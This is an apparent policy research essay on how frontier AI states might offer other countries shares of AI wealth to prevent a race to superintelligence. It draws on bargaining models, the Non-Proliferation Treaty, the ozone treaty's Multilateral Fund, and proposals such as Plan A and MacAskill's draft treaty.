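The surplus falls slowly and then steeply as the odds move away from even, which gives both states a reason to settle early. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance today, and next year's news is equally likely to move this to 65% or 95%. The surplus would then either rise to about 9,580 or fall to 3,689. The average is about 6,630, below the 8,409 available now. Forethought shows that this holds from any starting odds, because a move towards even odds always adds less to the surplus than an equal move away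 from them removes.

A leader may still want to hold out for better terms. If the two sides would split the surplus equally whenever they signed, the laggard would gain from signing now and the leader from waiting. But the laggard can compensate the leader for not waiting by offering it a larger part of today's surplus, and both would still be better off.

### States that value every unit equally

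The surplus in this example comes entirely from risk aversion. If a state valued the ten-thousandth unit as much as the first, a 10% chance of winning would be worth about 1,000 units to it, not 2.5. Its rival would want about 9,000, so the two would gain nothing from a deal.

The better assumption depends on what a government wants. A government that mainly wants its citizens to live well would get most of what it wants from the first few thousand units, so logarithmic value seems about right. One that wants to settle other star systems, or to spread its ideology as widely as possible, could use every unit. Governments contain people with both kinds of goals, and the officials who decide whether to race may be more ambitious than the public.

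### The risk of a shared catastrophe

The calculations so far assume that the race has a winner. But it could end in a war, or in a superintelligence that nobody controls. Suppose the probability of ending in one of these two ways is c, and that either would leave each state no better off than if it had lost. The minimum under logarithmic value then falls to 10^(4p(1 − c)).

With a 10% risk of catastrophe, the smallest share a state with even odds would accept falls from 100 units to 63. For a state with a 90% chance of winning any race that doesn't end in disaster, it falls much further, from 3,980 units to about 1,740. Even a state certain to win such a race would accept 3,980, so it should prefer an equal split to racing. A risk of about 7.5% would be enough to bring its minimum down to half. States that value every unit equally would be harder to persuade. At a 10% risk, one that was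 certain to win such a race would still demand 9,000 units, though that would leave the two sides about 1,000 to bargain over.

These figures treat extinction as no worse than defeat. If a government thinks it is worse, its minimum is lower still.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that anyone who expects the winner to take everything should also expect the race to be very dangerous. Superintelligence could give one state a decisive military advantage only if it improved too fast for others to keep up, and developers would then have the least time to learn to control it. A rival that saw this advantage coming would also have a reason to strike the data centres first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely these disasters are, so their argument supports using a substantial c but not any particular value.

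Racing can be rational for a state acting alone, even when it is dangerous. In one example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. If it doesn't build one, it sees a 20% chance that China will. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it builds. An agreement that reliably held China back would lower the 20% risk enough for the United States to wait.

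Katzke and Futerman think the dangers make the race a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. If they are right, each side needs only proof that the other has stopped, not payment. A promised share would matter more if the danger were real but not great enough to make both sides want to stop.

All of this assumes that the deal removes the danger. A treaty that divided the proceeds but let both states keep building would give them less reason to hurry, but much of the risk would remain. Michael Dickens similarly argues, in a reply to Forethought and finm (2026), *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, that if the two powers can cooperate at all, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad agreement on how to make it safely.

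### Sharing technology to keep a laggard out

A leader could also pay with technology. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model two states seeking "transformative AI", by which they mean a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. One state starts with more knowledge of basic AI than the other, and the game proceeds in rounds:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs money.
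2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause an accident that harms both states.
3. Any new discovery by the more advanced state may turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner then gains in every later round, and the loser suffers a loss in every later round.
4. If the race goes on, the leader decides how much of its knowledge to give the laggard.

Basic AI is also profitable. The two states divide the profits from knowledge they both have, while the leader keeps all the profits from knowledge only it has, so the leader gives up some of its profits when it shares that knowledge.

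In the cooperative outcome, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either side breaks these terms, both abandon the deal for good. The leader benefits because it is sure to reach transformative AI first. The laggard receives a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader experiments.

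Whether the deal holds depends on the gap between the two states and how profitable basic AI is. If basic AI brings little profit, a laggard that is far enough behind will accept the deal or give up. If the profits are moderate and the stakes of transformative AI are high, the deal holds only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to race because it might well win, while a leader that is three or more ahead refuses to share because it will probably win anyway. They cooperate only when the gap is two. Cooperation also requires that discoveries come fairly often and that each is unlikely to be the transformative one. If basic AI is too profitable, the two states race regardless of the gap.

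High stakes can make cooperation easier, because a leader with more to lose will share with a rival that is further behind to keep it out of the race. When Stafford and Trager reduced the harm from defeat in the same example from 4 to 1, the leader refused to share no matter how far behind the rival was.

The deal does not require perfect monitoring. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret. But it can't openly use what it finds, and an accident would reveal the research, which would end its supply of free technology. If transformative AI is likely to take a long time, or accidents are likely or damaging, cheating isn't worth it. In another version, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered. The leader hands over one piece of technology on a fixed schedule, and the laggard only has to notice whether it arrives. An unlucky leader might run out of things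 to share, and the deal would collapse even though nobody had cheated. In each version only one side can hide its actions, so neither shows whether a deal would survive if both could.

The model's results are less encouraging for cash payments. A laggard that receives cash and does no research falls further behind, so the leader has less and less reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and will start racing again while it still has a chance. The leader can foresee that too, so the agreement may never begin. This happens when basic discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far off. When discoveries are slower, payments can work, in some cases even where sharing technology does not. A national share is a payment, so if AI keeps advancing as fast as it has recently, the share would need some other means of enforcement.

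Stafford and Trager's deal also gives the laggard no compensation once the leader reaches transformative AI, whereas Forethought's deal gives it a share of the resulting wealth. The two deals could be combined. Shared technology would keep the laggard close enough to the leader to matter during the race, and the promised share would make it less afraid of losing.

They see the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a real example of their bargain. US intelligence had judged several of the countries that objected to the first American and Soviet draft capable of building a bomb within a decade. These countries demanded guaranteed access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the superpowers began revising the draft in the second half of 1967. This is good evidence that states close to a dangerous technology can demand something in return for giving it up. It is weaker evidence that the concession kept them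 from building weapons later, since they obtained only the vague promise in Article IV.

### States that care about relative power

Unlike the states in Forethought's example, governments that distrust each other care about what the other side controls as well as what they control themselves. At even odds, a state that accepted its minimum would have 100 units while its rival had 9,900. A rival 99 times as powerful could probably take the 100 units whenever it liked. Katzke and Futerman, who assume that states put survival first, count being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case, alongside human extinction. By that standard, 100 units might be worth little more than 1 unit.

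In the extreme case, a state cares only about the ratio between its own resources and its rival's. One side's gain is then the other's loss, so no division can make both better off than racing. If such states still thought in orders of magnitude, a state with a 90% chance of winning would demand more than 99.9% of the total.

The risk of a shared catastrophe would give even these states a reason to bargain. If each had an equal chance of winning the race and saw a 10% risk of a disaster as bad as losing, each would accept about 28% of the total.

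Most governments are probably less extreme. A state that mainly fears domination needs enough strength to deter an attack, but it doesn't need to match its rival. It would reject 100 units but might accept 3,000. Concern about relative power therefore raises the minimum acceptable offer, often by a lot, without making a deal impossible. It also changes what the share must include. A percentage of American profits would not protect China from an American superintelligence, so China would probably want to keep its own chips and nuclear deterrent, and perhaps have a say in what the United States built.

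An equal division might not be stable either. OscarD, another commenter on Forethought's proposal, worries that two separate camps would keep threatening each other, and would prefer a single superintelligence that both powers could influence. But the two governments would have to agree on its values and trust each other while they built it.

### How far ahead the United States is

To compare a promised share with racing, the two governments need to estimate their odds of winning, and their best evidence is the gap between their current models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged American ones by seven months on average, and sometimes by as little as four. In spring 2026, the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind.

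Then in July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models on a test of front-end coding. Axios ran an article titled *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. By late November the forecasts had turned against China again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

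The gap looks smaller in benchmark scores. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in the spring, according to The Next Web (2026), and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. Models whose scores differ by 3% can still differ greatly in what they can do, as the cyberattack test suggests.

A US lead of seven or eight months could mean very different odds of winning. China has time to catch up if progress stays gradual, but the lead might be enough to win if AI begins to speed up its own development sharply. In Forethought's example, the United States should accept an equal split if it has an 80% chance of winning but not if it has a 95% chance, and nobody can tell from the current evidence which figure is closer to the truth.

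The American lead over China also depends on policy. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the important question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Some of China's progress comes from the United States, through smuggled chips and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). If Washington cut off these sources, China would have a weaker claim to a large share, but the United States would also have less reason to offer one.

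### When the two sides disagree about the odds

Forethought assumes that both governments agree on their chances, which is unlikely when their own newspapers and testing centres disagree. If each government values every tenfold increase in its share equally, a deal can survive a large disagreement. Each could believe it had a 90% chance of winning, and the smallest shares they would accept would still total only about 7,960 of the 10,000 units. If both were equally overconfident, a deal would become impossible only once each put its chance above about 92%. If they instead valued every unit equally, that threshold would fall to 50%. At 60% each, they would together demand 12,000 units.

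Each side also has a reason to exaggerate its chances, because a state that seems likely to win can demand a larger share. It could prove its claim by showing what its unreleased models can do, but that might help its rival catch up.

A government that thinks it has already won the race is the hardest to bargain with, because the smallest share it would accept is close to everything. But it may be wrong about having won. The United States had a nuclear monopoly when it proposed the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb only three years later.

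A leader that is right about its technology may still overlook its rival's other options. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which the states that were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. A nuclear-armed laggard might also steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. Because of these options, the laggard would do better without a deal than its chance of winning suggests, and the leader would do worse. If a state has no such options and almost no chance of winning, the minimum it would accept is close to the 1 unit it would keep anyway, so it can't expect much for promising to stay out of the race.

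## What states without frontier AI can offer or withhold

Most countries have almost no chance of winning a race to superintelligence, so a promise to stay out of it will earn them very little. A state without frontier AI that wants a large share of AI wealth must have something else that a frontier state needs.

A state would cooperate for no less than its minimum acceptable share, and the buyer would pay no more than the cooperation is worth to it. Suppose smugglers move AI chips through one country's ports, and stopping them would be worth $5 billion a year to the United States. If the inspections and lost trade would cost the country $200 million a year, any annual payment between the two figures would leave both better off.

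Where the payment falls in that range depends largely on whether the United States has an alternative. A country that offers land for a data centre competes with every other country that has land and electricity, so it can't charge much more than its costs. A country with a leaky port has no such competitors, because securing ports elsewhere doesn't stop the leaks through its own.

### Chips and chipmaking machines

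A few states host companies that almost nobody can replace. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Nikon and Canon spent billions of dollars trying to match them and failed. TSMC in Taiwan makes roughly 90% of the most advanced processors, and South Korean companies lead in the fast memory that AI chips need.

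Dutch cooperation has already slowed Chinese chipmaking significantly. The government blocked exports of ASML's best machines to China and later restricted some older ones. But it acted under American pressure, and it would struggle to use the same power against the United States. ASML relies on an American laser division, and US export law covers foreign goods made with American technology. Europe also depends on the United States for defence, cloud services and energy. China has less leverage over ASML, but it can retaliate against European trade and is paying its own companies to develop replacements.

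### Sites and electricity

Many more states can offer sites for data centres. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre and finds that avoiding delays matters more to its owner than cheap power. A year's delay costs an American project about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value, while a doubling of electricity prices costs about $440 million. The paper estimates that a typical project takes 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany.

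A government with data centres on its soil can tax them, inspect them and, in a crisis, threaten to shut them down. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare this power to that of OPEC, the group of oil exporters. They think even a single-digit share of the world's data-centre capacity would give a country or bloc influence if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline.

Most hosts, however, would have less power than an oil exporter, because a company can't move an oil field but can build its next data centre elsewhere if it distrusts a government. It replaces its chips every three to six years anyway. Companies can also easily substitute one host for another. In the model, a one-year delay drops the United States from second to fifth among the ten countries studied. India has offered foreign operators a twenty-year tax holiday, which suggests that governments are competing to attract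 data centres rather than charging for access to their land.

### Shelter and smuggling

If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of new models, a company that disliked the limits could move to a country outside the agreement. Few countries could host such a company today, because training takes a great deal of electricity and a very large number of chips. More will be able to as training methods improve. A frontier state might therefore want to pay other countries to promise not to host this training, even years before they are able to.

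Paying states not to do something can give them a reason to prepare to do it. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, let factories in developing countries earn credits for cutting emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making refrigerants. As Barrett (2008) explains in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, a factory could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant, so it had an incentive to make more refrigerant. Similarly, a state that hoped to be paid for not sheltering AI projects might stockpile chips and court developers. A frontier state could avoid this by paying every country on the same terms, but it would then pay many countries that pose no danger.

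Enforcement of chip controls is more clearly worth paying for, because smugglers will use whichever route has the weakest checks. Trading hubs such as Singapore and Malaysia matter most. Scholefield and colleagues describe what governments would have to do or require of their companies. Sellers would report chip transfers, customs officials would trace shipments, and cloud companies would identify their customers and report how much computing power each one uses. This work is ongoing, so a yearly share would suit it well.

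### Customers and votes

States with large markets have another kind of leverage. The EU has about 440 million consumers and 17% of the world's GDP. Negele and colleagues think it could ask for guaranteed access to frontier models in return for access to its market, much as it made Switzerland accept free movement of people. American companies may find it hard to refuse because they will need foreign customers to earn back the cost of training, which some forecasts put at hundreds of billions of dollars for a single run by 2030. India is in a similar position, as an essay in Tech Policy Press called it OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025.

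This leverage may fail if governments start treating AI as a military technology. The Biden administration drew up rules, since revoked, that would have put limits on chip sales to 18 of the EU's 27 members, many of them American allies.

Small and poor states can offer or withhold mainly their votes and their consent. UN General Assembly resolutions aren't binding, so a single vote is worth little. But other countries would resent two frontier states that wrote rules for the whole world. Barrett recalls that when Britain took climate change to the UN Security Council, many countries without a seat there were angry because they wanted it left to the General Assembly, where every country has a vote. Consent has some practical value because governments that regard an agreement as imposed on them are less likely to look hard for smuggled chips.

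### Building a frontier model together

Mid-sized powers could pool their resources and build frontier AI themselves, an outside option that Brazil alone does not have. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. Their memo, published by an Oxford research group, addresses "bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some computing power but too little of either to keep up alone. They project the following costs from past trends, in billions of dollars.

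| Year | Leading training run | Leading computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 2026 | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| 2027 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| 2028 | 6.6 | 20.6 |

A $20.6 billion cluster would cost about 0.1% of the EU's yearly GDP, so a group of rich countries could afford one. Staying at the frontier would cost far more, because a leading developer pays for many experiments and may build several clusters. The projections may also be too low. Abecassis and colleagues note that Anthropic's chief executive expected training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the biggest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters at about $670 billion this year.

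The bridge powers would start with far less computing power than the United States or China. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. The EU plans up to five "Gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, which would narrow the gap considerably. But by June 2026, more than a year after the EU announced the programme, nobody had started building one.

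States without frontier AI seem to be in a better position on talent. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 work in or come from countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people who moved to California long ago, many of whom may not want to return.

The United States could also obstruct the project, since the coalition would in practice have to buy American chips. Coalition members could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment in response, but doing so would hurt both sides.

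A small chance of winning the race would add little to the minimum share the coalition would accept. In Forethought's example, a 5% chance raises it by less than one unit out of 10,000. The coalition's AI project would be more useful as insurance, because having its own model, even one several months behind, would make the coalition less vulnerable to a foreign government cutting off access.

The coalition could also demand concessions in return for cancelling its frontier AI project. The two frontier powers would need it to agree if they wanted to stop anyone else from developing frontier AI. The states closest to building a nuclear bomb won concessions in 1967 for a similar reason. But the coalition would probably have to spend billions of dollars on chips and staff before its threat to build frontier AI was convincing.

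### When many states have to agree

If a large treaty makes dangerous AI less likely, everyone is safer, including people in countries that didn't sign. Each state therefore has a reason to let the others do the work, and may prefer to stay out and avoid the cost of inspections. Economists call this free riding.

Barrett argues that a treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require them to change their behaviour substantially, and that success at one often comes at the expense of another. Almost every country joined the UN's framework convention on climate change, for example, but the convention did not require them to cut their emissions.

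The opposite problem arises when an agreement cannot work without a particular state. Suppose an AI treaty would be worth $10 billion a year to the United States, but only if ten named countries all join. Once nine have signed, the tenth can demand almost all of that. Every country would therefore prefer to sign last, which gives each of them a reason to delay.

Similarly, after the United States announced that it would not ratify the Kyoto Protocol, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for the carbon that their forests and land absorbed, as a condition of their own ratification. They joined, but the treaty achieved less.

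A published formula that treats all states alike would make it harder for a state to hold out for a better offer, because the United States could not improve its offer to one state without improving it for all. But the formula would not reduce free riding. To do that, treaty members have to withhold some benefit from states that don't join.

### How the ozone treaty won over China and India

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with both problems unusually well. It required countries to cut their use of CFCs, ozone-destroying chemicals found in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries that used little of them could wait ten years longer than rich ones to make the cuts. The treaty also mentioned help with technology, but it guaranteed no money.

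China and India refused to join the Montreal Protocol. They used only a small fraction of the world's CFCs, but their economies were growing. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger 2010) cites projections that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double CFC production from its 1986 level even if all four kept to the treaty's limits. Much of China and India's leverage therefore came from what they might do later. The same would be true of a country that might one day host a forbidden AI project.

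China and India both wanted rich countries to pay all the extra costs of giving up CFCs. In 1989 China proposed an international fund and asked for the more expensive substitutes free of charge. India wanted the technology to make the substitutes itself because it feared depending on foreign companies for them.

They got much of what they wanted at a meeting in London the next year. According to UNEP's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), the members set up a Multilateral Fund of $160 million for the first three years and agreed to add up to $80 million as more countries joined. The fund would cover "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra costs of complying. On technology, members promised only to take "every practicable step" to transfer it on fair terms. The Indian delegate said the new text met many of her country's concerns. Both delegations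 promised to recommend it to their governments, which later joined.

The London text also gave developing countries some protection if the money didn't arrive. A country that could not meet its targets for lack of funds or technology could notify the other members, who then had to meet and decide what to do before they could begin proceedings against it. A committee with equal numbers of rich and developing countries would run the fund, and if it could not reach consensus, a decision needed a majority of each group. An AI agreement could copy both rules, so that a frontier state could not demand restraint after it stopped paying, or decide alone how to spend the money.

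The Multilateral Fund's published budgets for 1991 to 2026 total about $6.2 billion, or some $170 million a year. Countries had to bargain over their grants. India lowered its demand for phasing out its CFCs to $101 million, donors offered $59 million, and they settled on $82 million, paid over about a decade (India Environment Portal, *To fix the hole*). China received $150 million, but India got about a fifth more per tonne of CFCs it produced, perhaps because it bargained harder or had higher costs.

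Trade restrictions gave countries a second reason to join the treaty. From 1993 members had to stop exporting CFCs to countries outside it, and they agreed to ban imports of products containing CFCs from those countries. Barrett reports that members never had to carry out these threats. Outsiders believed the threats because members stood to gain from the bans, which would stop factories from moving to countries without limits on CFCs.

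It is unclear whether the payments or the threat had more effect. Pfluger thinks the payments were the main factor, but also writes that China wanted to keep its export markets and that India joined partly to avoid sanctions.

The ozone treaty is encouraging evidence that payments can win over states that have little to gain from joining. It is weaker evidence for offering them a share of AI wealth, since its fund reimbursed costs and did not share profits. The costs were also low, because substitutes for CFCs were affordable and the companies that made CFCs were well placed to sell them. Pfluger doubts that the same approach would work where negotiators cannot define a feasible payment and back it with a credible threat of sanctions.

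A narrow AI agreement might meet the first of these conditions, because a government can estimate what inspectors and customs officers cost. But nobody could calculate what a country would lose by giving up the chance ever to have a frontier AI industry. Promising countries a fixed percentage of AI profits would avoid that calculation, which is an advantage over a fund modelled on the ozone treaty's.

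### Exclusion from AI trade

Some researchers would rely on trade restrictions instead of payments. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others for an International Artificial Intelligence Organization, which would certify that countries enforce common safety standards. To keep its certificate, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. If the United States and China both took part, a government that refused to join would lose legal access to the best AI systems.

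A frontier state can make membership more attractive by paying other states to join. If it also excludes those that don't join, staying out becomes worse for them, so it could get the same cooperation for a smaller share of its AI wealth.

But the threat to cut a country off from AI would be less convincing than the one in the ozone treaty. Members of that treaty gained by shutting outsiders out, whereas American AI companies would lose customers. Barrett notes that threats usually become less credible as they become more severe, and losing access to AI could be very severe. The threat would also fail if either frontier power kept selling. A country that the United States excluded could buy from China, whose government might welcome the business.

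Goods made with AI would be difficult to exclude. The ozone negotiators also considered banning products that were made with CFCs but no longer contained them, such as some electronics. Experts concluded that this was impractical. Customs officials would find it even harder to tell whether engineers had used a forbidden model to design a car. Exclusion could therefore cover chips, cloud services and access to models, but probably not most of the trade that AI makes possible.

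If two powerful states wrote the standards and decided which poor countries to cut off for failing to meet them, many governments would see it as coercion. Paying for inspectors and training would make the threat of exclusion easier to defend, since a country that still refused could not say it was unable to afford compliance.

### What governments offer now

No major government or UN body is offering other countries a fixed percentage of AI wealth. China has the most visible programme. In July 2026 it founded the World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 member countries, as Beijing Review's *Fair access and shared benefits* (2026) reported. At the accompanying conference in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in training courses and seminars over five years, and promised 30 countries the use of a Chinese AI system that warns of dangerous weather.

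These gifts are useful but small, and they would not grow if Chinese AI companies became enormously profitable. The state-run magazine mentions no limits on AI development that recipients must accept in return. China may still gain support for its views on how to govern AI, so the offer is partly a bid for the votes and legitimacy that small states can provide.

The United States mostly offers to sell its technology. Its AI Action Plan treats the spread of American AI abroad as a strategic interest, and the government has a programme to promote AI exports. A separate initiative, Pax Silica, aims to secure the AI supply chain with friendly countries, and the administration has said it will create an investment consortium to support it. Partners could earn money by supplying minerals, factories or data centres, but a country with nothing to supply would have no claim to any of it.

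The UN's plans for sharing are broader but have little funding so far. At the Shanghai conference, Secretary-General António Guterres called for help for developing countries, common safety standards and cleaner energy for AI, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). More than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-supported network to build AI skills. Guterres also said he would soon present recommendations for a Global Fund for AI. Such a fund, still only a plan in July, could one day collect and distribute national shares.

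### Cheap models that anyone can download

Most of these offers consist of access or training, and access is worth less when developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run without permission. Abecassis and colleagues report that some open models trail the best closed ones by only about three months in certain abilities, and that even American start-ups increasingly use Chinese open models. A government is unlikely to give up much for access to a model if it expects a free equivalent within months.

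Abecassis and colleagues expect this to change. Some licences already forbid most military uses, and security agencies may stop companies from releasing models that could help someone build a weapon. If that happened, the gap between free and closed models would widen, and access to the best ones would again be worth bargaining over. But a frontier state cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, so other countries could keep using the ones they had.

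Computing power would keep its value better, because even a free model needs chips and electricity to run, and a country with millions of users would need a lot of both. Frontier states could therefore still offer computing capacity if models were free.

### Whether such offers deepen dependence

In their Tech Policy Press essay, Joanna Wiaterek and Jan Pieter Snoeij warn that poorer countries increasingly have to choose between American and Chinese suppliers, and that strategic benefit sharing adds to the pressure. They point out that earlier promises to share benefits have rarely changed who holds power. For example, poorer countries have provided genetic material for medical research but have usually not received the resulting pandemic products.

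Abecassis and colleagues warn that a foreign AI supplier could copy sensitive data, withhold its best models or threaten to cut off service during a dispute. India had similar fears about relying on foreign suppliers for substitutes for CFCs, and some Indian critics called the ozone treaty "green imperialism".

Refusing foreign AI would not necessarily make a country independent, though. Abecassis and colleagues warn that a state that limits its use of frontier systems may fall behind in productivity, science and defence, and end up weaker than if it had been a customer. A poor country without a good alternative may reasonably prefer a contract that brings some benefit to refusing on principle and getting nothing.

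Money gives a country more options than free access to an American model, which ties it to that model. With money, it can buy from China, hire its own engineers or pay into a pooled project. Over time, it could use the payments to become less dependent on the giver.

Countries can also get better terms by bargaining together. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India might use the size of its market to demand both access to frontier AI and help building its own. The ozone negotiations are a hopeful precedent, since smaller developing countries benefited from a fund that rich countries created largely to win over China and India.

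Sharing AI wealth in exchange for cooperation works less well if frontier states pay only for the cooperation they need, because most of the money would then go to countries that are already rich. The Netherlands has ASML, the Emirates have electricity and Singapore has a busy port, but Chad has little to withhold. A formula based on population or poverty would give Chad more, but frontier states would need a reason other than leverage to agree to it.

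## The forms a share takes in current proposals

Several proposals would give something even to a country like Chad, partly so that every government has a reason not to steal dangerous AI or build it in secret. But of seven proposals written between 2023 and 2026, only one names a percentage that states would receive without paying. The others offer chips, access to models, the right to buy shares, or a fair distribution to be defined later.

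### A share of future wealth, with access to AI

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a scenario describing how governments could put off superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040*, the group's announcement, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to trace the world's AI chips, move them into data centres that both can inspect, and raise the permitted level of AI at the same pace.

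Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the offer to other states in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In return for following the rules, they get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth AI will generate. They join as observers, with something less than a real vote.

Alexander gives no figure for the share, but he does for the "citizen's dividend" in the same scenario, which rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for steep deflation. According to a footnote in the scenario, which a reader quotes below the announcement, world GDP grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s. World GDP is now a little over $100 trillion, so negotiators would fight over even 0.01% of the new total, which would be more than $2 trillion a year, about the size of Brazil's economy today.

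Alexander doesn't say what would happen to a state that refused. But the two powers would order the few companies that make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, so the state presumably couldn't buy new chips.

He also says that the offer "isn't strictly necessary", because no other country can do much with AI, and calls it a nice gesture. If he is right, the share is a gift rather than an inducement, and the United States and China would lose nothing by making it small or ending it.

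Plan A's difficulties suggest that other states' help is worth more than this. The plan has to hold for a decade or more, while chips and training methods improve every year. Alexander warns that once a university's computers are enough to train dangerous AI, no verified deal can work, because anyone could hide the machines. By the late 2030s, the two powers might need customs officers and police in many countries to look for hidden computers, and a share promised in 2030 would have given those countries a reason to help.

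### Whether the two powers would accept Plan A

Critics object that Plan A describes an incomplete deal. The scenario explains at length how the United States and China would watch each other's chips and could disable them in a crisis, but it gives much less detail on how they would decide which AI to permit. In one episode, a training method is banned if most nations, weighted by their bargaining power, consider it unsafe.

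Governments usually sign agreements to get something more predictable than a contest of strength. An official in Beijing or Washington would have to accept a definite new danger, that a rival could cripple their country's economy, to escape an uncertain one. It is also hard to design a dispute procedure that both powers would like. If other countries could break a tie, for example, China might fear that democracies would outvote it.

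The critics also doubt that China would want the deal. Plan A assumes that China expects to lose the race. But China's models are only months behind, the country leads the world in batteries, industrial robots and electricity production, and its leaders may not believe that a gap of a few months could be fatal.

The plan's defenders reply that they debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, and that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present situation. They concede that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but point out that the United States would then have more reason to.

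The answer on China is the stronger of the two. In Forethought's racing example, a state that considers defeat quite possible can prefer an equal split, even if it doesn't expect to lose. But the example assumes that each government knows what it would get by signing. Under Plan A, neither government would know which AI it could build five years later, so neither could confidently compare signing with racing.

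Critics argue that smaller states have a further reason to worry, because the governments carrying out any plan to spread power widely would prefer a similar plan that let them keep the power for themselves. Those governments could easily drop the other states' share of the wealth. The plan's defenders answer that power divided among several governments is still much less dangerous than power held by one.

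A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that if American leaders really believed superintelligence was near, they would hardly leave it to private companies, yet the scenario omits a government takeover. A takeover would make it easier for Washington to promise other nations a share, because it would own the profits, but it would also make the promise easier to break.

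### A stake in a joint project

The philosopher William MacAskill gives specific percentages in a draft treaty, part of Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). In his proposal, a group of mostly democratic countries would build AGI together and ban large training runs anywhere else. He models the project on Intelsat, a satellite consortium in which member states held shares.

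The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Other countries and large companies could buy 23% in stages. The last 10% would go, free of charge, to all countries "in good standing", with half divided equally among them and half according to population.

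If 185 countries outside the founding group qualified and the project paid out $2 trillion a year, each would receive a flat payment of about $540 million. Brazil, with just under 3% of the 185 countries' combined population, would receive almost $2.9 billion more, for a total of about $3.4 billion. That is about a third of the $10 billion it would receive from half a percent of the same profits. Chad would receive about $800 million in total.

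To be in good standing, a country must not have tried to train a model with more than 10^27 calculations without the project's permission, and others must be able to verify this. It must also not have hacked or otherwise attacked the members. Chad gives up nothing by meeting the first condition, since it could not train such a model anyway. The second condition is more valuable to the founders, because far more governments could try to steal a frontier model than could train one. MacAskill wants outsiders to benefit because they would then have less reason to spy, steal or race, and because he thinks it is fairer.

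A country that failed these tests would lose its equity, all AI-related trade, and members' promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. MacAskill presents this promise as a benefit, but others may see it as a threat because only compliant countries receive it.

The percentages are specified, but the payments are uncertain. MacAskill wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would attempt, and he cites a trend that would put the largest run at $1 trillion by the end of the decade. At that cost, the project might pay no dividends for years. Members would also have to replace the temporary treaty with a permanent one within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner, so they would be renegotiating their shares just as the shares became valuable.

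Deciding whether a country is in good standing would take two-thirds of the votes. The United States, with its 52%, could block such a decision but could not by itself take away a country's share. The draft does not make clear whether the free 10% would carry votes, because it ties votes to equity but lists influence over decisions as a benefit of full membership.

Giving away a tenth of the project would be expensive. If investors put in $1 trillion, the rest of the world would receive a stake worth $100 billion. MacAskill thinks the United States might still agree, because it would share the costs, attract foreign researchers, secure its supply of chips and keep control of most decisions. Its partners could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or build a rival project.

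For the same reason, the draft offers less to China, which could buy a stake but would not be a founder. If China valued every tenfold increase in its resources equally, as in Forethought's racing example, it would prefer even a tenth of the total to racing unless its chance of winning was above 75%. But its rival would control the project, and a government that fears domination cares about more than dividends. MacAskill expects to be wrong about many of the specifics.

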